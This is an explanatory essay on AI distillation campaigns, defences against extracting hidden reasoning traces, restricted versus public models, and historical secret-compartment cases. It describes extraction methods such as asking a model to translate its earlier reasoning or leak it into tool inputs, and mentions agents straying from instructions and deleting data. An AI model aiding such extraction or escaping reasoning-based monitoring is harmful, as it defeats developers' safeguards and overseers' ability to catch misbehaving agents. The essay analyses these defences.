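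These changes in effect separate models that had shared a private channel. Customers lose some convenience, since shared traces had let them move a conversation to a cheaper model and keep the reasoning so far. Anthropic had already separated its strongest public model, Fable 5, in this way. When Panfilov and colleagues ran their tests in July 2026, no other Claude model could read its traces.

The episode resembles the case of the public law model that could consult a private virology model. A developer can guard its strongest component well and still expose it through a weaker component that reads the stronger one's messages. In OpenAI's summer campaign, too, the operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning without breaking the encryption.

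### What the defences achieve and who pays for them

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new measures cut the data copiers collect by about 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports this as a 10- to 100-fold drop in the number of reasoning tokens copiers extract.

Anthropic can count only the copying it detects, so the fall will look larger than it is if some copiers now escape detection. The figure also doesn't show how much worse the student models are. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a student model's ability depends partly on how many outputs the copier obtains and partly on the copier's computing power. If Javaheri and colleagues are right, a copier can make up for missing reasoning with ordinary answers and more training.

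The measures work at three levels, according to 许. New customers can no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation with some models. Such edits had let copiers try repeatedly to extract the same reasoning. A two-stage classifier looks for extraction attempts, such as a request to translate the previous reasoning into another language. Accounts with repeated attempts face tighter limits, and Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the start of an attack.

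Safeguards against copying also burden honest customers. Some have had to rewrite software that relied on editing conversations. The classifier wrongly blocks fewer than one request in a thousand, but a customer who sends a million requests could still have several hundred rejected. Since late September 2026, Anthropic has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block, so this customer would also pay for the rejected requests. Anthropic has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from copiers and calls the lost revenue meaningful. It points out that companies have a reason to do nothing because copiers pay them, and that copiers can move to a less protected provider if other companies don't act too.

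OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, reports that in the company's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's staff designed these attacks, so the figures may not hold for methods they didn't think of. Automatic checks examine what the model sends to outside tools, because it could otherwise write its reasoning into a tool's input, where the customer can read it.

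O'Shei, a software developer, objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise agents. When an agent works on its own for hours, its reasoning often gives the first sign that it has stopped following instructions. A company that sees only the results may not find out until the agent has deleted something. Hiding the reasoning from copiers also hides it from customers, who are best placed to notice that an agent is misbehaving, although the AI's developer can still monitor it.

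### Restricted models and public ones

Copying campaigns show what happens to abilities that a company sells to almost anyone. Anthropic handles its most dangerous abilities differently, restricting access to its Mythos models while selling the Fable and Opus models to the public. The Stimson Center described Fable 5 as Mythos with safeguards added. If so, Fable 5's weights also contain the restricted abilities, including the ability to attack computer systems, and offering the two models as separate products does not divide that knowledge between them.

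Anthropic's test results support this view for Opus. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that the new public model did worse than Mythos 5 on cybersecurity tasks. Two months later, Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cybersecurity evaluation in the *System Card* (2026) that Anthropic published with its release. Anthropic still sold Opus 5.5 to the public and relied on safeguards to block dangerous requests.

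The same document shows that a model may lose little ability when it learns to refuse. In one test, Anthropic had a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. That version did slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 and better than Opus 5. The model already had the ability, and safety training affected whether customers could use it.

The filters also block legitimate requests. Because Opus 5.5 is so capable, Anthropic temporarily set its cybersecurity safeguards to block more borderline requests while it works to reduce false alarms. A model without the dangerous knowledge wouldn't need these stricter safeguards, but it would also be less useful to security staff who defend networks.

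Anthropic has also described a restriction that falls between filters and removable modules. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the company's explanation of how Fable 5 handles some requests for help developing competing models. To make the model's help less effective, the safeguards can rewrite the prompt, steer the model's internal activity, or apply a small set of extra weights. The last method resembles the adapters that Roland and colleagues tested, except that these weights reduce an ability instead of adding one.

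Anthropic does not tell users about these interventions, though it does tell them when it intervenes over cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation. It estimated that the silent safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison believed this was the first time the company had announced anything like this. An honest customer affected by mistake would get worse help and have no way to know that better help was available.

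Filters don't protect against theft, so someone who stole the Opus 5.5 weights would get all its cybersecurity skill. Restricting access helps against theft in one way, because a company that serves a model to fewer users can keep its weights in fewer places.

Restricted access should help more against copying, but companies have also distilled dangerous skills from public models with safeguards. Anthropic says that Zhipu, which the US agencies call Z.AI, distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models. The agencies say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, also mentions one distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model. The copiers may have learned mostly from harmless programming and security tasks, which the safeguards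 allow and which use many of the same skills.

### How much copying explains

Nobody outside the accused companies knows how much the copied data improved their models. Anthropic uses the campaigns to argue for keeping export controls on advanced chips. It says the companies' rapid progress, which some take as proof that the controls don't work, depends in significant part on abilities taken from American models. The US agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained by distillation. Neither Anthropic nor the agencies have published a comparison between a model trained with this data and the same model trained without it.

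Sokhansanj, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, doubts that the contribution is so large. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges Anthropic reported, yet its models are among China's strongest. This suggests that DeepSeek may have done little more than the distilling of one another's models that Elon Musk testified was normal among AI companies. But the figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers only exchanges with Claude that Anthropic detected, while the US agencies list models from three other companies among DeepSeek's teachers. A small number of exchanges can also be valuable if the teacher model uses them to grade the student's work.

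In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, objects to the term "distillation attack". He accepts that some Chinese companies have abused American interfaces and thinks it important to stop them. But in his view the abuse lies in the false identities and jailbreaks, not in distillation, which companies everywhere use. For example, Musk answered "Partly" when asked in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, and Nvidia trained its latest Nemotron models largely on the outputs of Chinese open models.

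Lambert also shows why it is hard to measure how much one model contributed to another. A developer might use GPT to write examples for training a small model that turns PDF files into clean text. The small model then processes a huge collection of documents, and the developer trains a new language model on the resulting text. GPT contributed to the new model but wrote none of the text it was trained on.

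Outside the companies, Panfilov and colleagues compared the traces they recovered from Claude Opus 4.8 with the reasoning of Kimi K3. In one example, they gave Kimi K3 a physics problem and the opening words of Opus's reasoning about it. Kimi K3's answer began with the same heading as Opus's and continued in nearly the same words. That fits the agencies' claim that Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs. But physicists describe this problem in standard terms, the borrowed opening pushed both models in the same direction, and Kimi K3 could have learned Claude's style from text other people posted online. Even if the match proved copying, it would not show how much skill the copying transferred.

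The legal dispute depends partly on what the copiers obtained. In a July 2026 commentary, Sokhansanj argued that trade secret law protects information only if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret, and that anyone with an account can get ordinary answers. Sokhansanj accepted that full hidden reasoning would be different, but saw no evidence that copiers were getting it. Panfilov and colleagues showed in August that copiers could get it, and OpenAI reported in September that someone had tried. Hiding reasoning may therefore give a developer a stronger legal claim against those who extract it, as well as a technical defence. Sokhansanj thinks computer fraud law is more promising, at least against copiers who open false accounts after a company has cut them off.

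Copying may even hold the copiers back. Lambert relays the investor Kevin Xu's argument that companies that depend on American teacher models will never learn the techniques needed to overtake them, and that cutting off these companies' access might force them to learn those techniques. Lambert also warns that broad rules against distillation would hurt American academics and small companies, many of which build on Chinese open models.

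Measuring how much distillation contributes would require training the same student model twice, once with the copied answers and once without. The accused companies could do this with their own models but have little reason to publish the result. Sokhansanj wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to study whether distillation makes dangerous abilities noticeably stronger, whether safeguards carry over from teacher to student, and whether models that anyone can already download would provide the same help.

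## Cases: how firms and intelligence agencies divide secrets

Companies have long hidden parts of their production methods from their own staff, and intelligence agencies let analysts see only the reports their jobs require, a practice called *need-to-know*. Unlike most AI partitions, these divisions have existed long enough to succeed or fail.

The comparison with AI has limits. An engineer who defects takes what she remembers, whereas a thief can copy a model exactly. One model also holds far more than one person can learn, so a single loss exposes more. An employee may wonder why a stranger is asking about nerve agents, but a model answers anyone with access unless its training or a filter prevents it. However, a developer can wipe a model's memory of a task, which no employer can do to its staff. The comparison is most useful for working out who holds which piece and what each piece is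 worth alone.

### A model of disloyal employees

Baldwin and Henkel (2015), in *Modularity and Intellectual Property Protection*, consider an owner who can't rely on the courts. To make a product, the owner has to reveal its secrets to N employees. Each is trustworthy with probability t and then never defects. The others leave to found a rival firm if that pays. As a monopoly the product is worth V. Once a rival exists, each firm is worth αV, with α below one half, and the market has no room for a third. An owner who simply trusts everyone can expect

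[t^N + α(1 − t^N)] × V.

For a product worth $100 million, with four employees, t = 0.9 and α = 0.4, the probability that all four are trustworthy is 65.6%. The owner can therefore expect $79.4 million, an average loss of $20.6 million. Selling a licence to a competitor before hiring anyone would bring slightly more, $80 million, because it leaves no place in the market for a defector. Paying for loyalty would not be worthwhile, because each employee could gain $40 million by leaving, and four bonuses of that size exceed the value of the monopoly. Irénée Du Pont, who made gunpowder in the early nineteenth century, similarly refused to match a rival's offers to his workers because more than twenty others knew as much and would have expected the same wages.

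Now the owner divides the product into two modules worth $50 million each and shows each module to only two employees. Each module has an 81% chance of staying secret. The owner can expect $88.6 million, so trusting the staff is now better than licensing.

The gain comes entirely from halving the number of people who know each module. If each module needed four people of its own, the average loss would return to $20.6 million, though individual losses would be smaller and more frequent. By the same reasoning, a developer who splits a model into three specialists but lets the same ten engineers handle all of them gains no protection against those engineers. Division also doesn't help if the staff are so unreliable that the owner should license anyway. With t = 0.5, division raises the value of trusting them from $43.8 million to $55 million, still well below the value of licensing.

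So far, each module has been worth stealing on its own. Baldwin and Henkel use a parameter β to measure how much the modules depend on one another. A defector can profit from one module at β = 0, but at β = 1 defectors earn nothing unless together they have every module. The next table assumes β = 1 and that the owner loses the monopoly only if both halves leak. In the last two rows, the employees are two pairs of siblings, and siblings always leave or stay together.

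| Who knows what | Chance that everything leaks | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| All four employees know both halves | 34.4% | $20.6 million |
| Two know each half, and each decides alone | 3.6% | $2.2 million |
| Each pair of siblings works on one half | 1.0% | $0.6 million |
| Each pair has one sibling on each half | 19.0% | $11.4 million |

Baldwin and Henkel call such groups clans. A clan whose members all work on one module makes the secret safer, because fewer independent decisions could expose it, but a clan spread across the modules can put the product back together, as customers do when they pool their access. AI components that run on identical weights might behave like a clan spread across the modules, since whatever makes one misbehave is probably present in the rest.

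A law model and a virology model are each useful alone, so their β is near 0. A secret share is worthless without the other shares, so its β is 1.

### Porcelain, tyres and computers

In the early eighteenth century, the ruler of Saxony kept the inventor of European porcelain locked in a fortress at Meissen. As the inventor neared death, he had to teach one successor the recipe for the paste and another the recipe for the glaze. Baldwin and Henkel present this as a successful division, since glazed porcelain was worth much more than either part. But by 1719, the year the inventor died, a factory in Vienna was making porcelain with the help of men who had left Meissen.

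In the 1960s, Michelin alone knew how to make high-quality steel-belted radial tyres. It separated belt-making from tyre-making and never rotated workers between the two, so only a handful of senior managers knew the whole process.

IBM's System/360 computer was also made of modules, yet many engineers left IBM to build competing disk drives and printers. Unlike Michelin, which did not sell belts on their own, IBM sold its modules separately and let customers plug in other makers' equipment, so an engineer who knew only one module could leave and start a business. An AI company that rents out specialists one at a time is in IBM's position, because a rival can sell a copy of one specialist without having the others.

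### Laboratories in China

Around 2000, multinational companies began opening research laboratories in China, even though courts there gave patents and trade secrets little protection. In *Conducting R&D in Countries With Weak Intellectual Property Rights Protection*, Zhao (2006) set out to explain why. Researchers interviewed in Beijing and Shanghai in 2002 seemed surprisingly unconcerned about theft. Some said that imitators lacked the ability to use what they took. Others saw little reason for anyone to steal their work. Intel's laboratory, for instance, wrote start-up software that runs only on Intel chips. When a project was close to becoming a product, the company might watch it more closely or move it out of China.

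Quan and Chesbrough (2010), in *Hierarchical Segmentation of R&D Process and Intellectual Property Protection*, studied the arrangement through a small survey and three case studies. They concluded that dividing research by level can protect it effectively, and that the modular designs common in information technology make this easier. Bourdakis Roldan (2021), in *Innovating in countries with weak intellectual property rights*, summarises the three levels they distinguished:

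- The architecture determines what the whole system will look like. It is the most valuable knowledge and stays at headquarters.
- The interfaces determine how the modules work together. This knowledge usually stays close to headquarters too.
- The modules themselves can go abroad. A local laboratory knows what it has to build, but not necessarily why.

Besides limiting losses, the division let companies do research abroad that they might otherwise have kept at home. According to Stanford APARC's *MNC R&D Labs in China*, Quan's 2004 survey of information technology laboratories in Beijing found that they were developing products for the world market rather than only adapting existing ones for local customers.

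It is harder to establish whether anything leaked. Zhao's analysis of 1,567 American firms found that they used technologies from countries with weak intellectual property protection more heavily inside the firm, which fits the theory, but the analysis didn't measure theft. Rice Business' *Loose Lips Sink Ships* describes a survey of 142 research centres in India, in which most companies that had split up their knowledge or used similar measures felt confident that it was safe. The survey had to use confidence as a sign of success because reliable figures on leaks are hard to get, but managers may also be confident because they haven't noticed a leak.

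The managers Bourdakis Roldan interviewed at six companies operating in China were less keen on dividing knowledge by level than on other measures. Some said it could isolate employees and harm innovation and efficiency.

### Compartments in the Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project to build the atomic bomb, wrote in his memoir that dividing knowledge into compartments was "the very heart of security". Each person was to know everything their job required and nothing else. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, tens of thousands of people worked on enriching uranium, most without knowing what the uranium was for. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* describes the project as the template for secret government programmes during the Cold War and after.

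In his talk *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman described two problems caused by withholding information from staff. Workers at Oak Ridge did not know that uranium dissolved in water can start a chain reaction in much smaller amounts than dry metal. A visiting physicist noticed how they were handling it, and the army had to let Feynman explain the danger. At Los Alamos, Feynman took over a group of young technicians who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers were for. They had finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them, they finished nine in three months. Part of the improvement came from running several problems at once, but Feynman gave much of the credit to the technicians, who began working nights and inventing better methods.

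The army's history of the Manhattan Project's security, which the US government declassified in 2014, counted 1,500 leaks, 200 acts of sabotage and 100 cases of espionage from 1943 to 1945, according to the New York Times' *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* (2014). The leaks included plenty of "loose talk", some of it within families, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *AHF*. These totals are a poor measure of how well the compartments worked, because investigators missed the worst cases. They had not realized that the Soviet Union, then an ally, was determined to steal the bomb.

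Two spies who went undetected at Los Alamos show how compartments can limit what a spy gives away. David Greenglass, a machinist, passed on rough sketches of parts from the workshop. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and their first bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed that design. Greenglass gave away so little partly because of the compartments and partly because he lacked the training to explain what he saw.

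Compartmentalization did almost nothing to limit Fuchs, whose work required knowledge of much of the design. His leak, the worst of the project, came from Los Alamos, where Groves had relaxed the rule most. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, had insisted that the scientists be free to discuss one another's problems, because they could not otherwise finish the bomb in time.

### What agencies failed to share before 9/11

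By early 2000 the CIA knew that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member, had a US visa, and that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. Nobody put the two men on the watchlist until late August 2001, according to the *9/11 Commission Report* (2004). By then both were in the United States, and less than three weeks later they helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

FBI offices also held separate pieces of the relevant information. In July 2001 an agent in Phoenix warned headquarters that extremists might be training at American flight schools. In August the Minneapolis office arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had raised suspicion while learning to fly large jets, but the agents there never saw the Phoenix warning. The difficulty resembles the evacuation problem given to groups of AI agents, in which no single AI's facts reveal the danger.

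Officials sometimes withheld information that the rules allowed them to share. Late that August, an FBI agent on a criminal case asked to join the search for Mihdhar. An analyst refused, citing the rules that separated intelligence from criminal investigations. The Commission concluded that she had misunderstood the rules, as had nearly everyone else involved. Officials could be punished for sharing too much information but risked little by holding it back, so when in doubt they tended to withhold it.

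The Commission objected to need-to-know systems in general because they assume that someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. It did not claim that better sharing would have stopped the attacks. It proposed that agencies write reports that many people could read, hold sensitive details separately, and make the reports searchable across agencies. The network would check and record each request for more detail.

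Wider sharing also led to losses. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks about 250,000 diplomatic cables from a network on which a great many military users could read them. In response, the State Department cut off that network's access to its cables.

### Tents at OpenAI

OpenAI adopted similar compartments for its staff. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft by Chinese AI rivals* (2025), which relays reporting by the Financial Times, describes a system called "tenting". Only employees admitted to a project, such as the o1 reasoning model, could see its code and data or discuss it. The company also took some systems off external networks and blocked internet connections by default.

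Staff found that the tents slowed development and made it harder for teams to work together. "You either had everything or nothing," one person said, adding that the company later began giving more people access to the specific things they needed. The article does not measure the delay or give an example of a leak that tenting prevented.

OpenAI reportedly sped up these measures after DeepSeek released a model allegedly trained on ChatGPT's answers. Tents can limit what a disloyal employee or an intruder can take, but they don't stop a competitor from training on a model's answers.

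### Assistants that know too much or too little

An AI assistant can undo compartments that an agency has maintained for decades. German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, interviewed former CIA analysts about this problem. If an agency trains an assistant on all its files, an analyst who works on Iraq might, with the right prompts, get the real names of the agency's informants in Asia. "Feed it enough, it knows too much," said Emily Harding, one of the former analysts. But an assistant trained on nothing secret can't help with secret work.

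Using one model for each combination of clearances would keep the files separate, but an agency with ten compartments could need 1,024 models. DOMBA instead combines two models for each answer, but it fails if both have learned the same secret.

The companies German describes keep secrets out of the weights altogether. Their systems use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a program looks up documents and adds them to the model's prompt:

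1. The analyst asks how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf.
2. The system searches a library containing only documents that this analyst may read.
3. It passes the relevant extracts to a commercial model running on secure servers.
4. The model writes an answer from them.
5. In many such systems, the software then deletes the question and answer, and the company that made the model never trains on them.

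A question about informants in Asia returns nothing, because the Iraq library has no documents about them and the model was not trained on any. All analysts can share one model, and changing someone's clearance requires no retraining. One supplier, Ask Sage, had 14,000 subscribing teams in 27 government agencies. The Pentagon's own platform, GenAI.mil, had more than a million users but more cautiously allowed only unclassified work.

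The protection is only as good as the permissions on the documents. *Preventing, Detecting, and Litigating Trade Secret Theft in the Age of AI*, a memorandum by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, warns that many companies have let access rights accumulate for years. An employee might never have found a sensitive file he was allowed to open, but an AI assistant with the same rights finds it in seconds. He can also ask the assistant about one component of a secret per session and combine the answers later, which alarms designed to detect bulk downloads will miss. A system that records what each user has retrieved could apply the Brewer-Nash rule and block access to some files once he has opened others.

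Retrieval also leaves the agencies with the problem the Commission described. If the report that would explain an Iraqi shipment is in the China library, the analyst's assistant will answer as though the report did not exist. An agency could have a separate program search every library and alert a human officer when two reports seem related, without showing either report to the analysts. That program would need access to every library, so it would be the most valuable component to steal. Most of the people German interviewed sell these systems, and they gave no figures on leaks prevented or connections missed.

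### Joins that someone can plan

Intel can specify how start-up software will connect to its chips before anyone in Beijing starts writing it. Michelin knew that every belt would go into a tyre. Neither company had to let the two sides talk freely, so dividing the knowledge did little to hinder the work, and someone who took one side's knowledge would have struggled to use it. These are the cases where division most plausibly limited a loss, although the evidence is mostly managers' own accounts. Greenglass's sketches support the same conclusion.

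Dividing knowledge slowed work mainly where people had to discover how the pieces connected as they went. This was true of Feynman's technicians and, by their own account, of OpenAI's staff. Before 9/11 the harm may have been much worse than delay, because nobody knew which reports belonged together until it was too late. The scientists at Los Alamos were also still finding out how their problems fitted together, which is why Oppenheimer wanted them to talk to each other and why Fuchs had so much to pass on.
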